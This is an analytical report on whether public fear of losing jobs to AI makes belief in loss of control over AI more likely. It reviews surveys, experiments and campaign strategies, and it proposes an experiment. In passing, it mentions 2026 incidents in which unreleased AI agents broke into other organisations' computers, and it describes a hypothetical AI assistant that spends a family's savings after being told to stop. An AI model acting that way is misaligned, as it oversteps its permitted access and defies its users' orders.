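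People who worried more about jobs also tended to worry more about superintelligence and about ceding control. All 120 pairs of the sixteen concerns were positively correlated. The average correlation was 0.48, where 0 means that two sets of answers are unrelated and 1 means that they match perfectly. That is a moderate relationship, in which differences in one worry account for about 23% of the differences in another. The average also includes pairs such as job loss and romances with chatbots, so it doesn't show how closely worry about job loss goes with worry about superintelligence.

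Travis M. also found that a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in all the answers, and interpreted it as a person's overall level of concern about AI. This adds little evidence beyond the first figure, because if every pair correlated at exactly 0.48, the leading factor would account for (1 + 15 × 0.48) ÷ 16, or 51%.

An earlier American survey, reported in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025), found much the same pattern. Its scale covered eight worries, including a threatened job, scam calls made by AI and a robot that recommends cancer treatment. The scale's reliability score of 0.87 implies an average correlation of about 0.46 between the worries. A scam call and a layoff have little in common except AI, so worries about AI can evidently be correlated without a shared mechanism.

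At least three explanations would produce these correlations:

fear for jobs → fear of losing control

fear of losing control → fear for jobs

fear for jobs ← distrust of technology companies → fear of losing control

Only the first would help a campaigner who hopes to use one fear to create the other. In the third, making people more afraid for their jobs would not change their fear of losing control. Some people may also tend to choose high answers to any question. The results can't reveal this, because all sixteen items were about AI and none was about an unrelated danger such as a house fire.

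The survey also asked only how concerned people were, not how likely they thought each outcome was.

People distinguish between the two kinds of danger. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* that answers about AI's existential risks and its immediate risks formed two separate factors. This is compatible with the single large factor in the Clearer Thinking survey, because two factors can be correlated. For example, schoolchildren's marks in maths and in languages form separate groups, though pupils who do well in one often do well in the other.

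### Worried about society but not about oneself

In the Clearer Thinking survey, 55% of people were highly concerned about AI's effects on society, and 35% were highly concerned about its effects on their own lives. About 43% were more concerned about society than about themselves, while 2.4% were more concerned about themselves. So for many people, concern about society doesn't seem to depend on strong concern about themselves.

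The two fears diverged further in a larger survey. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India in June and July 2026, with support from Google DeepMind. Among those with jobs, 37% thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would replace their job within ten years. Office and professional workers were more worried (40%) than manual and service workers (29%).

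Jacobs calculated two scores for each worker. The personal score covered the threat to the worker's own job and industry, and the societal score covered jobs nationally, the economy, politics and the country in general. In Britain and the United States, workers expected AI to be worse for society than for themselves. In Denmark, and especially in India, they expected the opposite. There, Jacobs reports, using AI at work was associated with a personal score 0.28 standard deviations higher and a societal score 0.17 standard deviations lower. These differences are small. A gap of 0.28 means the average AI user felt more personally threatened than roughly 61% of non-users.

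If fear for one's own job automatically spread to everything else about AI, the two scores should have moved in the same direction. But people who like AI may use it more and expect it to help the economy, which would lower the societal score however much they feared for their own jobs. The Indian sample was also unusually well educated, because Jacobs surveyed people online.

More importantly, the societal score doesn't cover loss of control. A programmer in Bangalore could expect AI to take her job, make India richer and one day escape human control. Jacobs's figures show that people can have either personal or economic fears about AI without having both, but they don't show how either fear relates to belief in loss of control.

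### What workers learn from using AI

In *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026) asked American workers how likely they were to lose their job to generative AI within two years. The average answer was 20% overall, 25% among people who used AI at work and 18% among those who didn't. But 40% of users and 53% of non-users put the chance below 5%, so a fairly small number of very worried people pull these averages up.

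Among users, each extra ten hours a week with AI was associated with a rise of 3.2 percentage points in fear of job loss, even when the researchers compared people in the same broad occupation. The most worried users were more likely than others to have AI write programs or do mathematics, while the least worried were more likely to have it help with writing. Hartley and colleagues think workers learn what AI can do by watching it do their own work. The researchers found no statistically significant effect of AI on job postings or layoffs, so the fear exceeds the job losses measured so far.

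If they are right, fear for one's job is partly a judgment about how capable AI is. That judgment connected job loss with loss of control in the worked example. Someone who has watched AI write in ten minutes what used to take her a week might also conclude that a system with an unintended aim would be hard to stop. Hartley and colleagues didn't ask whether workers draw this conclusion, but a survey of workers' fears could easily include the question.

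Their result may also arise simply because people use AI most in jobs that AI can do well. An experiment avoids this problem by choosing at random who uses AI. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024), in *Rage Against the Machine?*, did this with 1,041 working-age adults in Britain, and found that using generative AI did not make them feel more at risk and made them more positive about the technology. One session with the AI of 2024 is weak evidence about the effect of months with the AI of 2026, but the experiment is a reason to doubt that use alone explains the fear.

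### How many people have each fear

Trippenbach and colleagues reviewed the polls in November 2025 and found that about 60% of people in various surveys said they were concerned about losing control of AI. The same review cites a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 71% of Americans were concerned that AI would permanently put too many people out of work. But in a Pew Research Center survey of more than 5,200 American workers, only 32% thought AI would mean fewer job opportunities for them in the long run.

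All of these polls came before the AI companies disclosed the break-ins of 2026, which may have changed opinion about loss of control more than opinion about jobs.

Most people in a country can have each fear without the two being connected. If 71% had one fear and 60% had the other, about 43% would have both even if the fears were unrelated. Readers can tell whether the fears go together only if pollsters publish how the same people answered both questions.

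### Reading about catastrophe

The largest experiments on AI warnings examined the reverse of this report's question. They tested critics' claim that warnings about human extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi ran these three experiments in 2024, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, five about its immediate harms, or five about its benefits, while a control group read none. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, and in the later experiments they also rated how likely these outcomes were and how much they would matter.

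Headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, they raised the rating of AI's ability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points. In the second, readers thought immediate harms would matter less, a possible sign that the headlines had distracted them, but the third experiment did not repeat this result. Whatever people read, they considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

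Warnings about AI catastrophe don't seem to distract people from present harms. This applies only to individual opinion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such warnings might still affect what governments fund and regulate.

The result doesn't show that warnings about jobs make catastrophe more believable, because an effect can easily run in only one direction. Someone who hears that AI might end humanity can infer that it could also replace an accountant, but the reverse inference doesn't hold.

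The same experiments provide most of what is needed to test for an effect in the other direction. One group read only about immediate harms, and its members also rated existential risks. Hoes and Gilardi focus on the other headlines because their question was about those, but their data are public, so anyone could compare this group with the control group. The comparison would show whether reading about present harms in general makes catastrophe more believable. It wouldn't separate the effect of reading about job loss from that of reading about harms such as bias and misinformation.

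Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, measured beliefs about both loss of control and the replacement of workers. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions, and found little effect. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they also gave 97 people excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks. These people answered questions before and after reading, including whether they agreed that humans might become unable to turn off sufficiently advanced AI.

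After reading, participants saw AI's effect on society as much more negative and had less confidence in safety testing. Their views on whether AI would replace workers stayed about the same. The data were seven times as likely if these views had not changed as if they had (a Bayes factor of 7). The result on loss of control was inconclusive.

The questions about work covered AI's ability and people's preferences, such as whether AI would match human doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years and whether participants would prefer it to a person. The result therefore doesn't show that fear for one's own job stayed the same. The loss-of-control questions also differed before and after the reading, which makes a small change harder to detect. But several pages about catastrophe produced no clear change in belief in loss of control among 97 people, so detecting an effect from a story about a layoff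 would need a far larger experiment.

### An hour of direct argument

In March 2026 about 180 people came to Harvard University to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares spoke for 13 minutes. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience did the same for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how 89 people answered the same questions before and after the event.

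The audience twice chose among seven ranges to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies could develop it largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose by about six points, and 54 of the 89 people chose the same range both times. The median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range, which makes the change look bigger than it was because the median could only move by whole ranges.

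Newcomers changed their minds most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered theirs. This fits the idea that people with firmer opinions are harder to influence, though ten experts are too few to confirm it.

The audience chose to attend a talk on a book with that title, and their initial estimates were far above those of most AI researchers. No comparison group heard a different talk, and some people may have felt obliged to give the speaker a higher number. The result is weak evidence about the general public. Unlike most studies of AI messages, though, this one measured belief, and it suggests that a direct explanation of the danger can change belief without relying on fear about jobs.

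### Starting from jobs

To test whether fear for jobs affects other beliefs, an experiment first has to make people more afraid for their jobs, which is surprisingly difficult. In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang divided 2,440 American adults into four groups. They told three of the groups that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, respectively, and gave the fourth group no forecast.

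UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that only the forecast for 2060, not the one for 2026, raised worry about job loss by a statistically significant amount, perhaps because people found the later date easier to believe. Views on retraining and a universal basic income hardly changed in any group. Menon and Zhang called Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". AI has improved a great deal since then, so the same forecasts might have more effect now.

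Extra detail made little difference in the Clearer Thinking survey either. About half of the participants read only a one-sentence definition of each concern, and the others also read a longer description with examples. The longer descriptions raised average concern by 0.14 points on a scale from 0 to 4, too little to distinguish from chance.

One study suggests that fear about jobs can change beliefs about something other than work. ScienceBlog describes research from Munich and Vienna in which people who saw AI as a destroyer of jobs lost faith in democracy, apparently because of that belief rather than actual job losses. The result may not extend to loss of control, because someone who thinks politicians are letting AI ruin her profession has an obvious reason to think less of democracy but no comparable reason to think that AI will resist being switched off.

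Existential risk did worst in the test of campaign messages by Trippenbach and colleagues, but there are two reasons not to treat this result as evidence about credibility. The test measured willingness to act more than belief. It also ranked the messages against each other. Participants answered fifteen questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages from a set of eighteen, so one message had to come last even if people believed all of them.

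The researchers also ran focus groups, where people cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own job with political action. They often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. A bookkeeper who sees losing her job as a problem she should solve with an evening course probably won't see it as a sign of what AI might do to everyone else. This is a guess, because the focus groups weren't about loss of control, but many people may not connect the two fears without help.

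### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have made people more afraid of losing their job to AI and then measured whether they thought loss of control more likely. Such an experiment would not be hard to design. Researchers would assign employed people at random to read one of six texts of similar length:

| Group | Text |
|---|---|
| 1 | A neutral article about AI |
| 2 | A claims handler loses her job to AI |
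| 3 | An explanation of how job loss and loss of control are connected |
| 4 | The claims handler's story, followed by the explanation |
| 5 | A claims handler loses her job because the work moves abroad |
| 6 | An AI assistant spends a family's savings after they tell it to stop |

The explanation would have to be true. It could describe how the abilities that let AI replace the claims handler would also make a system with an unintended aim harder to stop, and how a company without its old staff may have nobody who can take over from the AI. It should also make clear that the AI that took her job was doing what its owner wanted.

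Afterwards, everyone would estimate the chance, from 0 to 100%, that people will lose control of AI, defined so that merely depending on AI doesn't count. They would also estimate the chance of a house fire, to show whether fear raises estimates of risk in general. Separate questions would measure how capable they think AI is, how afraid and angry they feel, and how much attention they think loss of control deserves.

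The first four groups would show whether job loss persuades people more once they know how it is connected to loss of control. If L₁ is the average estimate in group 1, and so on, the extra effect is:

(L₄ − L₃) − (L₂ − L₁)

Suppose the averages are 10%, 11%, 13% and 18%. The claims handler's story adds one point by itself and five points for people who also read the explanation, so the extra effect is four points. Without Group 3, which reads only the explanation, researchers might credit the story with the three points that the explanation adds on its own.

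Group 5 would show whether the effect depends on AI. If a job that moves abroad raises belief in loss of control as much as a job lost to AI, then fear of losing a job raises that belief whatever the cause of the loss. If only the job lost to AI raises it, and without any explanation, that would count against the strong form of the argument about AI, which says that fear for jobs does little for belief in loss of control. The answers about AI's abilities would help show whether people had taken the layoff as evidence of more capable AI.

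Comparing groups 2 and 6 is the most direct test of the skin cancer analogy. The family's assistant ignores an order to stop, which is a small, personal example of what loss of control would be on a large scale. If the argument is right, this story will make loss of control more believable than the layoff story does. The researchers would need to test both stories beforehand and adjust them until they were about equally frightening. Otherwise, a difference might arise only because losing the family savings is scarier than a layoff.

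Such an experiment would need many participants. In the worked example, mass job loss raised the estimated chance of loss of control by about three percentage points. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 25 points, which is plausible given how much people disagree, researchers would need about 2,200 people in each of the first four groups, or 8,700 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting an extra effect of three points. Asking everyone for an estimate a few weeks beforehand could cut that by roughly half, if people's two answers were fairly consistent. It would also show whether the explanation convinced sceptics or only people who were already worried. A follow-up survey a month later would show whether the change lasted.

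Reading about a claims handler is still very different from being one. Researchers could study real layoffs by surveying the staff of several insurers now and a year from now, when some will have lost their jobs to AI. They could not assign the layoffs at random, but they could randomly choose which laid-off workers read the explanation before the second survey.

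## Whether campaigners should use fear of job loss to win belief in loss of control

Campaigners already connect the two fears, without waiting for such an experiment. PauseAI's campaign *AI is not just coming for your job* calls for a halt to work on the most dangerous AI systems until developers can prove to independent evaluators that the systems are safe. It begins with lawyers, translators and drivers losing their work, calls job loss "only the tip of the iceberg", and goes on to human extinction. Because the tip is part of the iceberg, the metaphor suggests that job loss and loss of control belong to one causal process, but for the most part they don't.

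People who argue about such campaigns often have different aims in mind. A campaigner may want people to pay attention to AI, to support a particular policy, or to think loss of control likely, and a message can achieve one of these aims without the others. A nurse might sign a petition for AI safety tests because she has seen AI misread a chart, even if she has never thought about loss of control.

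### Getting attention for AI

The case for talking about jobs is strongest if the aim is to get attention. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages and found that those about jobs did far better than those about extinction. They suggest that people avoid thinking about their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and take little interest in dangers unconnected with their own lives. They admit that they are applying these ideas from psychology to AI without direct experiments.

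Protests about extinction have been small. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a March 2026 rally outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that drew a couple of hundred people at most. An AI-generated picture of it showed a dense crowd and a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS", while one of the real signs read "MAY YOUR GPUs CHIP AND SHATTER". John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, told Transformer that "we have to take side roads to get to the destination".

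In London, PauseAI protested with Pull the Plug, a group that focuses on present harms. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports that about 300 people attended at the peak, compared with a few dozen at a PauseAI protest the summer before. The alliance may have increased turnout, but AI was also in the news more by then.

Even Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy and opposes building a popular movement for AI safety, agrees that jobs attract attention. In *AI & Jobs*, he calls job disruption one of the few effects of advanced AI that mainstream politicians already understand. But attention to layoffs is different from attention to loss of control and could reduce it, as attention to COVID-19 reduced attention to climate change.

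### Winning support for a policy

People can support the same policy for different reasons, so a campaigner who wants a law may not need anyone to believe in loss of control. Trippenbach and colleagues expect worries about jobs, children and relationships to add up to "policy demand", much as worries about dirty air, wildlife and energy supplies merged into environmental policy. Politicians might respond with safety tests before release, independent audits and rules on liability, which would also help prevent catastrophes. The researchers concede that politicians might stop at shallow measures such as age limits on chatbots.

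Their main example, the suicides of young people who had confided in chatbots, suits their argument better than job loss does. A company that has to test whether its chatbot encourages self-harm could also test whether it resists being shut down. But no safety test would stop well-behaved AI from replacing translators. People who fear for their jobs are more likely to ask for retraining, income support or limits on automation. Leicht reviews such policies and finds none both effective and politically workable. He expects politicians to fall back on familiar measures, such as the restrictions on automation at American ports.

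A halt to AI development could serve both groups. Sterri and Skjelbred (2025), in *Automation and its Discontents*, propose using anger about job loss to win one:

rapid automation → mass unemployment → labour movements unite across borders → a ban on advanced AI research → less risk of catastrophe

Workers would protect humanity "incidentally" while trying to save their jobs. The argument about AI doesn't affect this proposal, because workers don't need to believe in loss of control for it to work. Sterri and Skjelbred prefer it to waiting for an AI accident to frighten people into a ban. Companies can dismiss an accident as a glitch they have fixed, and there may be no serious accident before the catastrophe.

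The argument's weak point is timing, because AI might become dangerous in a laboratory long before it replaces most workers. Sterri and Skjelbred answer that investors will stop paying for research unless companies sell useful products along the way, so mass automation should come first. But in 2026, unreleased models broke into other organisations' computers while the United States had nothing like mass unemployment, which counts against this answer. Sterri and Skjelbred also think the job losses would have to come quickly, because workers who are replaced gradually may each blame themselves for failing to retrain rather than see a shared problem.

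Not all workers lose from AI, either. A bill announced by Senator Bernie Sanders's office in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop the building of AI data centres until safeguards protected both workers' share of the gains and "the future of humanity". That would take work from the electricians and plumbers who build them. Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *Why Isn’t American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?*, reports that data centres accounted for all the growth in American non-residential construction spending in July, and that building unions have fought proposals to halt data-centre construction. The American Federation of Teachers, which works with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers in AI, also doesn't support a national halt.

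Unions want AI regulated. Axios' *Unions prepare for battle over AI in 2028 elections* (2026) describes union leaders demanding significant rules at their national convention in June, though they also saw data centre construction as a source of work for their members. Several unions signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a statement about keeping humans in charge of AI, alongside PauseAI and other groups that worry about extinction. But unions sacrifice very little by signing a statement, whereas electricians lose wages if a data centre is stopped.

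### Would a popular movement keep its aim?

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, Leicht worries mainly that a movement built on popular causes would drop the risk it started with. Leicht compares such a movement with road safety campaigns, which can move from seat belts to speed limits and still judge their success by counting deaths. Campaigners can't measure a fall in the risk of extinction this way. The useful policies also change as the technology does, so a movement that had demanded a pause at the level of GPT-4, a model from 2023, would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. Leicht expects members to drift toward causes with clearer victories, such as fighting big companies.

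A movement could also damage support that already exists. In 2025, 99 American senators voted to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws. Leicht thinks public opposition to the ban was influential because it looked genuine, and would have been less so if AI safety groups had visibly organised it. He would prefer separate groups that each represent one constituency, such as workers or artists, so he doesn't oppose all campaigning on jobs.

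Alex McCoy, who builds left-wing alliances for the advocacy group Humans First, thinks this avoids politics. He told Transformer that Congress will pass AI laws one way or another, and that those laws will leave out the concerns of people who don't organise.

Sanders is a useful test of Leicht's fear because he campaigned on jobs and then took up the central risk instead of dropping it. In October 2025 his office warned in *Sanders Releases Report on Big Tech Oligarchs’ War Against Workers* that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. In September 2026 he and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence and a pause on advanced AI until new safety rules exist.

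But fear for jobs may not be the reason. In February Sanders had met Nate Soares and his co-author, Eliezer Yudkowsky. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines'* (2026) links the bill to a series of incidents with rogue AI agents. The bill is unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, according to Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

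### Making loss of control believable

Supporters of campaigns about jobs say little about belief in loss of control. McCoy points out that people who worry about everyday harms may still "believe in Skynet", the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, but this means only that a person can have both concerns. Sherman is concerned with willingness to act, and thinks the task is to persuade people "that they can make a difference", not that superintelligence is bad.

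McCoy links the two fears by describing worries about jobs and surveillance as "symptoms" of one problem, a group of investors and executives whom nobody can hold to account. That lack of accountability could explain why a company rushes out unsafe AI, but not why training gives a system an aim that nobody intended, so a public laboratory with excellent oversight could still lose control of its AI.

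People can worry about AI's present harms without believing that it could cause a catastrophe. Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) reports that many people on the left oppose AI because of data centres, surveillance and bad working conditions, yet regard extinction risk as hype that makes technology companies look powerful. After the news of the agent break-ins, the magazine publisher Nathan Robinson asked how AI could kill everyone: "What's the mechanism?" More stories about layoffs would not explain that mechanism to him.

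How much belief in loss of control matters depends on which policies are necessary. If ordinary testing rules would be enough, a coalition of people with different worries could win them. But some people in AI safety think that only drastic measures would help, such as an international halt to the most advanced research. They also think governments will not take such measures without understanding the danger. To them, talking about layoffs is mostly a distraction.

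Some also warn against alliances whose members use the same words for different things. "Loss of control" can easily be misunderstood in this way. Trippenbach and colleagues report that one group of worried office workers described AI as part of a wider loss of control, but the remarks they quote are about exploitation and rich people chasing money. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* finds little cohesion between striking Hollywood writers, neighbours of a planned data centre and researchers who write about superintelligence. These groups could all campaign to keep humans in control and still disagree about what the law should say.

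### Believing it for the wrong reason

Suppose a payroll clerk loses her job to AI, concludes that AI is taking over everything, and so believes people will lose control of it. Even if loss of control is a serious danger, she has not learned why, which affects how valuable her belief is.

Belief in loss of control may not last if it rests on fear of job loss and the news about jobs is good. If a clerk who fears for her job finds better work, she loses her reason to worry, though AI systems are no easier to correct than before. The Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research (SIEPR) describes the effects on employment so far as more nuanced than an imminent "AI jobs apocalypse". Leicht's follow-up, also called *AI & Jobs*, points out that Republicans could reassure voters by presenting AI as a trade of office jobs for construction jobs. If electricians were doing well, that message could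 reassure the clerk too, and a campaign that depended on her fear could lose her support.

However, people don't always give up a belief when the reason for it disappears. Many Spaniards still blamed the ozone hole for global warming decades after the Montreal Protocol. This persistence would help a campaigner, but the clerk would probably also keep believing in loss of control even if researchers solved misalignment.

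She may also ask for the wrong remedy. A generous redundancy payment would make up for much of what she has suffered, but would do nothing about an AI system that people can't shut down. A ban on AI research would do more, but Sterri and Skjelbred acknowledge that a ban led by labour movements could also stop safety research, if workers saw that research as a step toward the systems that would replace them.

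### Whether it is honest

In *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who wants faster AI development, objects to organisations that survey the public to find whatever will turn people against AI. He respects people who sincerely fear extinction, though he strongly disagrees with them. He has a point about campaigners who would say anything that worked, but testing messages isn't dishonest in itself. A doctor may tell a vain patient that smoking causes wrinkles because he will listen to that warning, and smoking does cause both wrinkles and lung cancer. She would be lying only if she told him that wrinkles turn into cancer. A campaigner can likewise warn about jobs and loss of control in the same speech, as long as she doesn't say that one leads to the other when she knows it doesn't.

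The audience may make that mistake without the campaigner's help. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, a post in favour of coalitions, treats correcting misconceptions as important but advises against bluntly correcting people's exaggerated fears about data centres, because the corrections sound condescending and do more harm than good. Tact is reasonable, but a campaigner who never corrects the clerk because the mistake is useful is exploiting it almost as much as if she had taught it to the clerk herself.

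The Center for AI Safety campaigns on jobs more openly in *The AI Wage Loss Dashboard Is Live* (2026). The dashboard estimates the wages that people in each American state lose through job cuts attributed to AI. The organisation states that the estimate leaves out jobs AI creates, productivity gains and people who find new work. The estimate still depends on employers' explanations for the cuts, so it would be inflated by AI washing, in which employers blame AI for cuts they made for other reasons.

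Sterri and Skjelbred's proposal is much harder to defend. They think workers must feel the pain of automation before they will organise, so campaigners might have to support faster automation in the short run and oppose measures that soften it, such as a basic income. Some people would hasten layoffs while others organised the workers, and Sterri and Skjelbred admit that the plan might be self-defeating if the public found out. They call it ethically dubious, but less so than letting accidents happen, because people usually accept automation for its long-run benefits to almost everyone. That defence is weak, because a ban on advanced AI would cut off much of those benefits. And if the clerk learned that her allies had opposed income support to keep her angry, she would have good reason to doubt everything else they had told her, including about loss of control.

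### Three messages about jobs

Campaigners who talk about jobs can be making very different causal claims.

| Message | Causal claim | If hiring recovers | Remedy it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI will take your job, so fear it" | AI → job loss | The reason for fear goes | Protect jobs |
| "AI able to do your job is able to do much else" | job loss ← capable AI → other dangers | Still true if AI keeps improving | Test or limit capable AI |
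| "AI that replaces you also removes your leverage" | capable AI → job loss → loss of influence | The danger recedes, at least for now | Secure people's power as well as their income |

The message "AI will take your job, so fear it" may well be true, and it can win attention or support for protecting jobs, but it gives no reason to believe in loss of control. People who find loss of control more likely after hearing it have either let a bad feeling about AI affect their judgment of a different risk or assumed a connection that the campaigner never stated.

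A better message is "AI able to do your job is able to do much else", because job loss and loss of control both depend on what AI can do. AI that can run a payroll can also read documents, move money and write convincing emails. A payroll clerk can see this without losing her job if a campaigner shows her how AI performs on real work. The Center for AI Safety does something similar when it presents its wage figures alongside scores from the Remote Labor Index.

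However, the clerk could just as reasonably conclude that AI will be very useful. To make loss of control believable, the campaigner has to add that developers can't yet reliably make AI do what they intend, and could mention the agents that broke into other organisations' computers. These points would be nearly as persuasive without any mention of her job.

The message "AI that replaces you also removes your leverage" presents job loss as part of how people lose control. PauseAI makes this point when it asks what society will look like once the people who did the work "no longer have a seat at the table". The claim is plausible if AI replaces enough people, but a single layoff is weak evidence for it. If employers start hiring again, the clerk is right to worry less, because an employer who needs her has to bargain with her. The message also shows why money alone would be a poor remedy because,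 as Leicht notes, a government could later stop the payments.

This message makes a catastrophic loss of human influence believable. A union organiser who tells laid-off clerks that "we are losing control" is right if she means control over wages and laws. She would need separate evidence to claim that nobody could switch the AI off.
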